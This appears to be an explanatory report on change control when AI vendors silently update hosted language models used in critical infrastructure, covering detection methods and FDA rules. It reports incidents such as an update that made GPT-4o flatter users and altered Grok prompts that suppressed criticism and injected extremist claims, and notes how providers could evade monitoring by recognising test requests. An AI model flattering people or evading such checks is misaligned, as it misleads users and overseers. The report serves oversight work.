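# Change control for vendor model updates in regulated critical infrastructure

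## What can change in a vendor's model, and who answers for it

Change control is the procedure an organisation follows to propose, assess, test, authorise, record and, if necessary, reverse a change to an approved system. Hospitals, airlines and grid operators have long applied it to pumps, flight computers and relays, where an untested change can injure people. The procedure is based on the assumption that changes come through someone the organisation knows, such as a technician with a work order or a supplier with a service bulletin. An outside company that trains and hosts an AI model can alter it without a work order or a service bulletin.

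At a hospital bedside, in a cockpit or in a grid control room, dozens of alarms can go off together, many of them from a single cause. An assistant could rank these alarms by sending them as text to a large language model on the vendor's computers and displaying them in the order the model returns. If the vendor replaces the model overnight but keeps its name, an alarm that used to come up first may come up fourth the next morning, even though the assistant's program, settings and configuration files are identical.

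People act on that order. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies on using AI in computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment. It lists alarm errors among the risks, because they distract staff and lead to further human error. It also warns that staff who rely too heavily on the AI can miss whatever the AI misses.

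The same guidance describes where industrial plants use AI in terms of the Purdue model, which sorts a plant's networks into levels, from sensors and actuators at level 0 to business systems at levels 4 and 5. Predictive models typically run at levels 0 to 3, where they detect anomalies and forecast maintenance. Language models typically run at the business levels, potentially on data exported from the plant. In hospitals, AI mostly reads medical images, and language models are used mainly for paperwork such as drafting notes. Airlines use learned models largely on the ground, for maintenance and planning. Using a language model to rank live alarms is therefore not yet common practice in plants, hospitals or airlines. CISA and its partners advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants. An assistant that only reorders a list for a person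 to read formally complies with that advice, although the order determines what the person reads first.

### Vendor, integrator, operator

The vendor supplies the model, the integrator builds it into a product, and the operator runs the product. A cloud host often stands between vendor and integrator and can make its own changes. For example, Microsoft's Azure service applies content filtering by default to OpenAI's GPT-5 models, while OpenAI's own service does not, according to *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a study of what nine vendors and seven hosts disclose.

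Regulators hold accountable the parties they have authority over. For a medical device, that is the device maker, which in the example is the integrator. In aviation it is the company holding the design approval, along with the airline, and on the US grid it is the utility. The vendor is usually none of these. It sells one general service to many customers and decides on updates for all of them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's checks before an update to its chatbot ChatGPT: test sets for mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, safety tests, hands-on trials by staff, and a trial on a small group of users. None of these checks covers the ranking of alarms. The integrator and the operator therefore answer for a decision they had no part in, and the operator may hear of it only if the integrator tells it.

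In voluntary guidance, CISA and its partners advise plant owners to agree on roles with the AI manufacturer, the equipment supplier and the integrator, and to ask suppliers where the models inside their products run. Shared responsibility is also a problem under European law. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, starts from the premise that AI systems change frequently and that a change can bring new legal duties.

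### The layers that can change

A model's name refers to a whole serving stack, the software and hardware that run the model. A change in any layer can alter the model's output.

| Layer | How a change there alters the output |
|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers learned in training | Further training shifts answers across many tasks, including tasks the vendor did not mean to touch |
| Numerical precision | Rounding the weights to fewer bits saves money and can tip close calls the other way |
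| Inference software | A fault in a compiler or chip setting can garble the output of a sound model |
| System prompt, standing text placed ahead of each request | One added line can change length, tone and accuracy |
| Safety filter | A separate classifier can block an answer, so that an alarm about a drug overdose might come back as a refusal |
| Routing between models | Identical requests can reach different models or differently configured servers |
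| Retrieval data, documents the system looks up | A revised guideline changes the answer while the model stays the same |
| Tools the model can call | Adding or removing one changes what the model can find out or do |

Vendors also adjust how much computation a model spends on each answer. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints in the spring of 2026 to three changes in the software around the model, not its weights. Anthropic first lowered the default reasoning effort of its coding product. A caching bug then kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning. The third change was a new line in the system prompt that capped final answers at 100 words unless a task needed more detail, and a broader set of tests later showed that it caused a 3% drop on one evaluation. None of the changes affected the interface through which other companies call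 the models directly, so an alarm assistant built on that interface would not have been affected, but one built on Anthropic's toolkit for agents would have been exposed.

xAI's Grok 4 shows a similar split. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) tested how far chatbots endorse pseudo-science. In October 2025 the scores from Grok's website ranged from 10 to 92. Two weeks later they sat between 70 and 75, with no documented version change, while the mean score through the programming interface stayed at 24.8. That pattern points to a layer above the weights, perhaps the system prompt, though xAI published no explanation.

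Retrieval data often belongs to the integrator, and a single release can change both the data and the model. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) separates a vague change-log entry for a medical AI system into a retrained portion of the model and a refreshed library of clinical guidelines. These changes need different evidence, because a reviewer can read the new guidelines but the retrained model has to be tested.

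### Updates and drift

Vendor changes can cause harm even when they are announced, as the retirement of old models shows. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined how open-source applications moved off models that vendors were shutting down. In 14 of 180 genuine migrations, the application had failed silently because its error handling turned the vendor's refusal into something that looked like an answer. One program that identified dog breeds returned "Golden Retriever" every time. An alarm assistant with the same flaw would keep showing the same plausible order.

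A vendor can also announce a model change somewhere that software doesn't check. According to Abraham and Bucknall, the Chinese vendor DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat while the model behind it changed across ten releases in nineteen months. DeepSeek's release notes recorded the changes, but software that checked only the name would not have detected any of them.

A silent update is a change a vendor makes to a service's output without telling users or changing the service's name. In April 2025, OpenAI made a silent update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. It expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. The update had passed the company's tests and pleased trial users, although some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. In wide use, the model flattered people and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three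 days after completing the rollout.

Other changes are accidental, and the vendor cannot give notice of them until it discovers them. InfoQ (2025), summarising Anthropic's own report, describes three overlapping faults in August and September 2025. A routing error affected 16% of requests to one model in its worst hour, a misconfigured set of chips corrupted output for several days, and a compiler fault disrupted the step that selects the next word. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) observes that, in practice, regressions after vendor updates go unnoticed until users complain.

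Drift is a loss of accuracy that occurs when conditions change but the model does not. CISA and its partners describe models losing accuracy because new data differ from the training data, or because a plant has altered its process. For example, an alarm assistant may encounter unfamiliar patterns after a hospital ward buys new monitors or a utility connects large batteries. Usage varies, and Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, use "behavioral drift" for changes that vendors make. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Returning to the earlier model can undo an update but does not fix drift, which may require retraining and therefore another update. Replaying stored alarm lists helps to tell the two apart. If the old lists now produce consistently different rankings, something in the service has changed. If the rankings are the same but performance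 on new alarms has fallen, the cause is probably drift.

Announced updates alone vary widely. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site presenting research by the nonprofit Future Society, sorts 143 changelog entries into eight archetypes. The entries, from October 2023 to January 2025, come from Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI. They include a longer maximum output for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, web search in Mistral's chatbot, an iPhone app for Google's Gemini, minor performance improvements and updates to developer tools. The article finds that 61.1% of the updates could increase systemic risk, through new features, greater capability or wider deployment, and that 4.8% focused on safety and security.

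"Could increase" is a judgement about kinds of update, not a count of harms, and a changelog lists only what the vendor chose to include. Some entries matter more to an operator than others. An iPhone app changes nothing in a grid control room, while a new search tool might change the ranking of alarms.

### What a version number tells

With conventional code, engineers can compare two versions line by line, see that an update changed the display but not the alarm logic, and limit their retesting accordingly. They cannot do this with a learned model, because its behaviour depends on a very large number of weights acting together, and comparing the old weights with the new does not show which answers will differ. Even the vendor cannot simply predict an update's effect from the effects of its parts. OpenAI judged that the changes in its April 2025 update had each looked beneficial, but that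 in combination they may have pushed the model into flattery.

Average scores can also hide new errors. The article on the OECD site reports that updated models scored on average 10.2% higher on graduate-level questions than at their first release, and 32.3% higher on mathematical reasoning. A model with such gains can still fail on cases the old version got right. Chishti and colleagues ran 25 programming prompts on seven Claude models. Database and login code stayed consistent across models, but structured output varied. One newer model wrapped its results in extra data, and others returned errors or empty results. An alarm assistant built to read a plain list could fail because of the extra data alone. The team ran each prompt only three to five times, by hand and through a website, so the test illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how common it is.

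A version number also leaves out most of the serving stack. The hosting companies Together AI and Groq both serve the same weights of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but Together AI states that it uses four-bit precision, while Groq does not disclose its precision. For reasons like these, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), written for the European Commission, uses changes in behaviour to decide when a modified model counts as a new one.

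### Where a hosted model breaks the loop

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes the ordinary change-control loop in its catalogue of controls. FedRAMP's *Configuration Management (CM)* reproduces the loop for cloud services sold to the US government. Its impact analysis covers security and privacy. A reordered alarm list may harm neither, so an operator has to add safety to the analysis. The larger difficulty is that each step depends on control over the system that the operator of a hosted model lacks.

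1. Baseline. The organisation records the approved configuration, against which it judges later changes. For the alarm assistant it can record the model's name, the integrator's prompt and the settings, but not the weights or the vendor's filter. The model name that comes back with each answer is the vendor's own assertion. Abraham and Bucknall found no vendor among nine that lets an outsider verify that the model in service is the one it evaluated.

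2. Request. Someone proposes the change in writing. With a hosted model that happens inside the vendor's company, if it happens at all, and the operator's review board has nothing on its agenda.

3. Impact assessment. NIST asks for an analysis before the change, which requires a description of it. Eight of the nine vendors keep a public changelog, but only two flag safety-relevant changes there.

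4. Test. NIST asks the organisation to test and document a change before finalising it, and for the most sensitive systems to analyse it in a separate environment first. Vendors do test, against their own purposes. Anthropic ran several weeks of internal tests on its word-limit instruction and saw no regression. The operator's first test of a silent update takes place in live service.

5. Authorisation. In its stricter form the control blocks a change until the approver has signed. That works only where the organisation decides who can alter the system, and here the vendor's engineers can.

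6. Installation. Nothing arrives on the operator's side, and the switch may not happen at a single moment. OpenAI took two days to roll out its April 2025 update and about 24 hours to reverse it. During such a changeover, two identical requests could reach different versions.

7. Record. The log shows the same model name before and after. An investigator who wants to know which model ranked the alarms on the night of an accident cannot find out from the log. Routine monitoring does not help much either. Guidance from the Missouri Office of Administration, based on a NIST publication, relies on checking a system against its approved baseline to find unauthorised changes. In this case the check passes, because everything the operator recorded is still in place.

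8. Rollback. NIST asks organisations to keep earlier configurations so that they can return to them. The operator of a hosted model holds no copy of the old one, and only the vendor can bring it back. What the operator does control is fallback, a switch to a different method. CISA and its partners call for a mechanism that reverts to conventional automation or manual work. For the alarm assistant that could be the old list with fixed priorities, provided it is still installed and the staff still practise working from it.

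## Detecting an unannounced change from outside

An operator who cannot inspect the vendor's model can still test it, for example by replaying stored alarm lists and comparing how the model ranks them. One changed ranking is weak evidence of an update, because a language model often answers the same request differently even when the vendor has changed nothing. To detect a silent update, the operator has to collect many answers from before and after it and check whether they differ by more than chance would explain.

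The tester also has to choose what to compare the service with. Much of the research concerns substitution, where a provider quietly serves a different model from the one it sells. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes this from a changed configuration under one dated name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. A tool called LLMmap can tell 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy from eight crafted questions, but it was designed to ignore small changes. An operator under change control wants to detect those too, because it approved one particular configuration.

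### Why identical requests get different answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token it computes a score *z* for every entry in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

*T* is the temperature, which the customer can often set. At temperature 1, the service draws a token at random according to these probabilities. Near zero, it almost always picks the most likely one.

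Setting the temperature to zero removes the deliberate randomness, but the token scores still fluctuate. A server processes requests from many customers in one batch, and the batch size slightly alters the arithmetic. Successive requests may also reach different chips. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks in August 2025 and plotted the returned probabilities. Each candidate token's probability varied between requests around a steady average. Their method tests for a shift in that average.

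### Log-probability tracking

Some services return each token with the log probabilities of the leading candidates. A log probability of −0.1 corresponds to a chance of about 90%, and −2.3 to about 10%. These numbers are more informative than the text because if the most likely token's probability falls from 90% to 85%, the answer will usually read the same, but the log probability changes immediately.

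The method uses the shortest request possible.

1. The tester sends the single letter "x", asks for one token of output and records the log probabilities of the top candidates. Services return between 5 and 20 of them. The tester repeats this *N* times, ten in the laboratory tests.

2. Later, the tester sends the same request another *N* times.

3. The tester lists every candidate token that appears in either sample. Where a token is missing from one answer's list, the tester fills in the lowest value on that list, because the missing token cannot have scored higher.

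4. For each token *i*, the tester averages the log probabilities in the earlier sample and in the later one.

5. The distance between the samples is the average gap between these means, taken over all *n* tokens:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

6. A permutation test shows whether *S* is larger than chance would produce. The tester pools all 2*N* answers, deals them at random into two groups of *N*, computes the distance again, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of random deals whose distance is at least as large as the real one.

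Suppose only two candidate tokens appear. Their means were −0.30 and −1.40 last month and are −0.42 and −1.18 today, so *S* is (0.12 + 0.22) / 2, or 0.17. Whether that is large depends on how much the service normally fluctuates. If the service has not changed, the labels "last month" and "today" are arbitrary, and the real split should look like a random one. If only three in a thousand random splits give an *S* of at least 0.17, the p-value is 0.003, and the tester has good reason to conclude that the service has changed. The test does not identify the cause, which could be new weights, a new system prompt or new chips.

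To measure how small a change the method can detect, Chauvin and colleagues built the TinyChange benchmark. They made 58 variants of each of five open models, which had between half a billion and eight billion weights. Some variants had between 1 and 512 steps of further training on real chat conversations. Others had a fraction of their weights deleted, or small random numbers added to all of them. The team ran each test 1,000 times on every variant and also compared each original with itself, mixing in unrelated requests to imitate a busy server.

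The detection score is the chance that a changed model produces a larger distance than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, compared with 0.878 for repeatedly asking 100 algebra questions from a standard knowledge test and 0.670 for model equality testing, which compares whole answers. The confidence intervals for log-probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so log-probability tracking may not be more accurate, but it is much cheaper. Checking hourly for a year at GPT-4.1 prices costs about $0.14 with log probabilities, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with model equality testing.

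The method's advantage is clearest when the damage is slight. It reliably detected a change when about one weight in a thousand had been deleted, whereas the algebra questions needed about one in sixteen and model equality testing needed half. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of every weight. After one training step on one of the models, LoRA had moved the weights about 1/3,000 as far as ordinary fine-tuning had. The benchmark's models are also far smaller than the commercial models an alarm assistant would probably use.

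### Four months of watching live services

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 live endpoints, each a particular model at one of ten providers. They sent the "x" request every hour for more than four months and collected over 1.7 million responses. To detect changes, they compared each day's 24 samples with those of the day before, and flagged a change only if the distance exceeded its recent average by 12 standard deviations and was also above 1.0. They did not use the permutation test to raise alarms because running it every hour with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 440 false alarms per endpoint per year.

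This rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints at seven providers, or 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 were on open-weight models, which anyone can download and which users might expect to be the most stable. Nearly all the alarms came from companies that host those models, including 11 at Chutes, 9 at Fireworks and 7 at Nebius. xAI and Microsoft's Azure accounted for the rest. One of the Azure alarms concerned OpenAI's GPT-4o, while a dated version of GPT-4o on OpenAI's own service showed no detected change from June to December 2025.

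OpenAI's 19 endpoints triggered no alarms in a total of 6.9 years of observation. At the study's average rate, they would have triggered about six, so the result is unlikely to be luck. But it shows only that there was no large shift in the first token after the letter "x". A distance of 1.0 means that the candidates' probabilities rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7 on average, and many changes that the laboratory test would detect are smaller than that. The rule could also miss a new safety filter that acts only on medical text, or a setting that shortens long answers. Operators therefore still have to test an endpoint on their own tasks, even if it triggers no alarms.

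An alarm shows that a provider's output probably shifted and stayed shifted for a while, but it does not show what the provider did. Chauvin and colleagues wrote to some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius would not discuss specific cases, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation from providers, nobody can calculate how many of the 37 alarms were false or how many changes the rule missed. One alarm at Chutes probably reflected a superficial change in the tokenizer, the component that converts text to tokens, because the probabilities stayed the same and only the decoded tokens differed.

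### Services that return only text

Most services return no log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues obtained them from 164 (23%) of the 710 endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to models from many providers. Providers can also restrict access without warning. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests sent through OpenRouter, though not through its own interface, so one-token requests through the gateway stopped working.

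*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that uses "border inputs", requests for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's top choice. At temperature zero a model normally returns the same token every time, so a small change in its weights doesn't show in the output. When two tokens are tied, however, the answer flips between them, and even a very small change breaks the tie. To find border inputs, a tester sends many one-token prompts three times each and keeps any that return more than one answer. The tester then records 50 answers to each of five border inputs and later checks whether both tokens still appear.

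Three answers to one border input are a poor check, because if two tokens are equally likely, all three answers will agree a quarter of the time. Averaging over five inputs makes the check more reliable, and in live use the team counted only shifts that lasted at least four days. On the enlarged TinyChange benchmark, the method scored 0.9 with hourly checks that cost $2.20 a year. Model equality testing, the next best method that uses only text, scored 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67.

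In the live trial, the team checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The changelog of the host Together AI confirms one of them. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B, a different model twice the size, so software still requesting the old model would have received the new model's answers.

The team found border inputs on only 73% to 78% of the 131 endpoints it searched, depending on how thoroughly it looked. The method is particularly difficult to use on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. For OpenAI's gpt-oss models on Amazon's service, those steps are hidden, so a tester can't see the first token the model produced.

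*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, which sends about 800 short, ordinary prompts, turns the answers into numerical vectors that represent their meaning, and measures how far the distribution of vectors has moved from the baseline. It adds up the evidence from one check to the next, which avoids the false alarms that come from testing every few hours. In trials on small models, it detected a new model version, a lower numerical precision and a change of inference software at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

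The live results include a rare confirmed cause. In December 2025 the monitor flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail, whose staff confirmed that they had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed, though the model stayed the same. In November, for one Chinese open-weight model, nearly every check of DeepInfra's endpoint triggered an alarm, while the developer's own endpoint triggered none. An operator whose host behaves like DeepInfra's endpoint has no stable baseline for comparison.

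### Comparing the service with the model it claims to run

The methods above compare a service with its own past, so they would not detect that the vendor was already serving the wrong model when the operator took its baseline. Substitution audits instead compare the service with a copy the tester trusts.

Model equality testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin published in 2025, compares a service's answers to a few dozen prompts with reference answers, which can come from a local copy of the model or from stored answers the service gave at an earlier date. The tester counts the positions at which pairs of answers differ. If the service's answers differ from the reference answers more than the answers within each set differ from one another, the tester rejects the claim that the models are the same.

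*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service. The tester generates many answers to the same prompt with a local copy of the model, scores every answer by how unlikely its tokens are under that copy, and finds where the service's answer ranks among the local ones. If the models are identical, the service's answers should be spread evenly across the ranking over many prompts. A cluster at one end indicates a different model. Because the prompts look like ordinary traffic, a dishonest provider has difficulty recognising them and sending them to the genuine model.

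These tests have trouble with legitimate variation, because two companies that faithfully host the same open model may use different temperatures, repetition penalties or default system prompts. To allow for this, *API-TAIL*, an audit published by Mei, Tian and colleagues in October 2026, scores each answer by how surprising it is under the claimed model, then adjusts one temperature so that the batch as a whole is as surprising as expected. This corrects for most legitimate differences, because they shift every answer together. If a provider sends some requests to a cheaper model, individual answers remain very surprising after the adjustment. The audit counts these and compares the count with a threshold that the team set by running the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

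The audit falsely flagged the provider at most 6.9% of the time on 26 honest endpoints. When a substitute model answered one request in ten, the audit used 200 requests and detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. Model equality testing and the rank-based test, calibrated against the same honest configurations, detected none of the substitutions they were tried on.

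The hardest substitute for the audit to detect was the previous release of the same model. On longer answers from the developer's own platform, the audit detected it at most 7% of the time, even with 400 requests. This weakness matters for change control because a vendor's routine update also replaces one release with an adjacent one.

The audit and the rank-based test also need the model's weights on the tester's own computer, so they can't be used on closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, also from October 2026) describes a test that needs only a trusted endpoint, such as the vendor's own. The test asks the service five trivial questions, such as picking a number from a list, because each model has its own pattern of answers when choosing "at random". Comparing fifty answers to each question with 1,000 stored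 reference answers was enough, on average, to separate all 240 pairings of 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. A check costs between $0.003 and $0.048.

This audit often rejected an unchanged model when the team tried 26 changes to its settings, sometimes after a change as small as a neutral system prompt. That is a serious flaw for someone trying to prove fraud, but it matters less to an operator, since a new system prompt is also a change the operator never approved. An operator that stored the reference answers on the day of approval could use the same test on a closed model without a second endpoint.

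| Method | Compares the service with | Needs the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Its own earlier answers | No, but the service must return log probabilities |
| Border inputs | Its own earlier answers | No |
| Stability Monitor | Its own earlier answers | No |
| Model equality testing | Earlier answers or a trusted copy | Only when the reference is a local copy |
| Rank-based uniformity test | A local copy of the model | Yes |
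| API-TAIL | A local copy of the model | Yes |
| Trivial-choice audit | Answers from a trusted endpoint | No |

### Sentinel questions from the operator's own task

None of these tests involves an alarm, so an operator can add sentinel questions, a fixed set of requests taken from its own work that it repeats on a schedule. For the alarm assistant, these would be stored alarm lists, some routine and some dangerous, each with the order that experienced staff agreed was right.

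*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, defines a simple measure for such a set:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr\left[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\right]$$

Here *g* is the outcome that a version of the system produces for request *x*, and *D* is the share of requests whose outcome differs between one version and the next. *RADE* uses broad outcomes, such as answering, declining or passing the case to a person. For the assistant, a better outcome to compare would be the alarm it puts first. If the first alarm differs on 6 of 200 lists, *D* is 3%.

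*RADE* treats a value above zero as a reason to review the requests whose outcome changed, not as proof of a fault, because the new outcome may be better than the old. The measure also misses changes in content that leave the type of outcome the same. If the operator records only whether the assistant returned a ranking, a reversed ranking counts as no change, so the operator also has to score each ranking against the agreed order.

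Before using the set, the operator should run it several times on the approved service to see how often the first alarm varies by chance. If the first alarm already differs on 2% of lists from one day to the next, a *D* of 2% is not evidence of an update. A small set can also miss a change. If an update alters the ranking of one alarm list in a hundred, a set of 200 lists would miss it about 13% of the time, and a set of 300 about 5%. A random sample of past lists would contain few rare emergencies, so the operator has to add them deliberately.

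Sentinel questions can also work without direct access to the model. The integrator usually holds the account with the vendor, and the hospital or utility may see only the ranked list on a screen. It then cannot request log probabilities or send the model the letter "x", but it can often run a stored alarm list through the product in test mode. This tests the integrator's prompt and retrieval data as well as the vendor's model.

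Chishti and colleagues propose automatic gates that block an update if it fails sentinel tests. A gate works when the deployer can choose whether to adopt the new version. After a silent update, a failed test can only trigger an alert or a fallback.

### How a test can mislead

A provider can treat test requests differently from real ones. For example, it could easily recognise a lone "x" arriving every hour and answer it with a stored copy of the old response. Chauvin and colleagues argue that this would create inconsistencies elsewhere and damage the provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. For a vendor selling to hospitals, an accidental difference is more likely than a deliberate one. Test requests sent from a separate account at a quiet hour may reach different servers from the live alarm traffic. The safest arrangement is to send test requests through the same account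 and settings as real alarms, at irregular times.

Abraham and Bucknall propose that a measured shift on a fixed set of prompts should require the vendor to document it, but they concede that vendors could tune their models to the known prompts while behavior on other prompts changes. They suggest rotating the prompts or keeping some private. An operator can do the same by withholding its sentinel set from the vendor and adding new cases each month, while keeping enough old ones for comparison.

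Contract terms may restrict the testing needed to detect a change. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine vendors restrict benchmarking in their terms, either outright, as Cohere does, or through bans on competitive use that could extend to it. An operator testing its own alarm assistant is hardly a competitor, but written permission would be safer.

Treating every alarm as a fault is a mistake, because a method that can detect a single step of fine-tuning will also detect changes that no nurse or controller would notice. A detector is useful mainly for deciding when to begin revalidation, which determines whether the change matters.

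### Changes that vendors admitted

A model's behaviour can change for weeks while its name stays the same, as faults at Anthropic showed in August and September 2025. According to the company's status page, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), one fault degraded a small share of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, and the share grew from 29 August. A separate fault affected some requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 from 26 August to 5 September. Anthropic added the older Claude Opus 3 to its incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), on 12 September and closed the incident on 17 September. The company told users that infrastructure bugs alone caused the problems and that it never lowers quality to cope with demand. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the company also admitted it had taken too long to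 notice the problems.

A fault that affects only some requests is hard to detect from outside. In the worst hour, when the routing error affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4, a tester who sent 20 requests had about a 3% chance of missing it. In the weeks when it affected a small percentage, a daily check of that size would usually have found nothing. Even a misrouted request could return a correct ranking. To catch such a fault early, an operator would need to send hundreds of requests a day or keep a record of its staff's complaints.

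xAI's chatbot Grok had three incidents in 2025, each involving changed instructions rather than a new model name. In February, Fortune (2025) reported, users found that the system prompt told Grok to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI reverted it and blamed an employee. In May, someone altered the prompt of the Grok account on the social network X at about 3:15 in the morning, according to the company statement that VentureBeat reprinted. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The person had got round xAI's review process, and the company promised stricter checks, published prompts and a monitoring team working around the clock, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes. In July, an update to other code brought back a set of old instructions,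 and Grok posted offensive material for 16 hours before xAI disabled it, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

Users caught the first Grok incident because xAI had made the prompt public, and the other two because the output was outrageous. An alarm list in a slightly worse order would cause no outcry. A set of test questions about alarms would probably have missed all three changes to Grok, since none of them concerned alarms. Missing them would not have harmed the operator of an alarm assistant, but the operator would still need to know about the lapse in xAI's review, because the next unreviewed edit could affect anything.

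### Proof of which model ran

All of these tests infer a change from its effects. A vendor could instead prove which model produced each answer. With a zero-knowledge proof, the vendor publishes a digital fingerprint of its weights, then attaches a certificate to an answer showing that those weights produced it, without revealing the weights. Chauvin and colleagues cite zkLLM, a system that does this for language models. For a model with 13 billion weights, each proof takes several minutes to generate and is about 200 kilobytes. That is far too slow for ranking live alarms, but it might be tolerable after an accident if the vendor had kept the weights and investigators wanted proof for a single logged answer. TOPLOC, a lighter system, checks a compressed trace of the computation and has considerably less overhead, but it also requires the vendor's cooperation.

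Another way to detect a change is remote attestation, a feature that lets some server chips sign a statement of exactly which software they have loaded. The vendor would have to run its service on such chips and publish the fingerprint of each approved version, and nothing obliges it to do either.

The hosting company Replicate offers the closest thing Abraham and Bucknall found on the market. It names each deployed version by a hash, a short code computed from the version's contents, so any change to the contents produces a different code. Customers can keep calling an old version by its hash. The scheme costs little, but customers still have to trust Replicate to run the version it names. A proof of the weights is also incomplete, because it doesn't cover the system prompt or the safety filter unless the vendor includes them.

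## Medical devices: changes authorised in advance

What happens after an operator detects a change depends on the rules of its industry. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if it is intended to help diagnose or treat patients. The FDA requires the device's maker, rather than the hospital, to assess each change and decide whether the agency must review it.

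The FDA does not regulate the language model inside a medical device. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the maker must evaluate the finished device. The FDA has already cleared at least one such device, UpDoc, in December 2025. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that prepares FDA applications, describes how UpDoc uses a language model to converse but follows a fixed protocol under clinicians' supervision.

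In the bedside version of the alarm assistant, the integrator is the device maker. The assistant would probably count as a device, because nurses would use its ranking to decide which patient to treat first. Suppose the FDA has cleared it through a 510(k), a submission showing that a product is substantially equivalent to a device already legally on the market. That clearance covers one particular version, and the integrator must judge every later change against it.

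### When a software change needs a new submission

Under US regulations, a maker must submit a new 510(k) before making a major change to a device's intended use, or any change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), still the agency's final guidance on the subject, breaks this rule into four questions that the maker answers in order.

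1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity? If it has no other effect on the device, the maker usually just documents it.

2. Does the change only restore the device to the specification the FDA last cleared? If so, documentation is again usually enough. An integrator that went back to the approved model after a faulty update could rely on this answer.

3. Does the change affect a risk of serious harm, meaning an injury that needs medical treatment, permanent impairment or death? The maker probably needs a new 510(k) if the change creates or alters such a risk and the cleared device does not already control it. The same applies if the change calls for a new safeguard against serious harm.

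4. Could the change significantly affect clinical performance that is directly tied to the intended use? If so, the maker probably needs a new 510(k).

If the vendor replaces the model behind the alarm assistant, the first two questions don't exempt the change, because new weights are neither a security patch nor a repair. On the third, an oxygen alarm that drops from first place to fourth could delay treatment and kill a patient, but the integrator may already control that risk with conventional code that puts life-threatening alarms at the top, whatever order the model returns. The fourth question would still be hard to pass, because ranking is the assistant's whole purpose and a new model could change how well it ranks.

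The FDA's guiding principles make it harder to update a model without a submission. An improvement counts as a significant effect, just as a deterioration does. If the risk assessment found that the change could matter, the maker still needs to submit even when the device passes routine tests. An unexpected test result reopens a decision not to submit. The maker also cannot easily argue that a bad ranking would be rare, because software failures tend to be systematic. Where the maker cannot estimate the probability of harm, the FDA tells it to judge the risk by severity alone. The maker also has to compare the changed device with the one the FDA last cleared, so several minor changes can together require a submission.

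All of this assumes that the maker knows about the change before it happens. The regulation covers a device that is "about to be" significantly changed, and the maker may not distribute a changed device that needs a new 510(k) until the FDA clears it. After a silent update, nurses could be using a significantly changed assistant before the integrator has started its assessment.

### The predetermined change control plan

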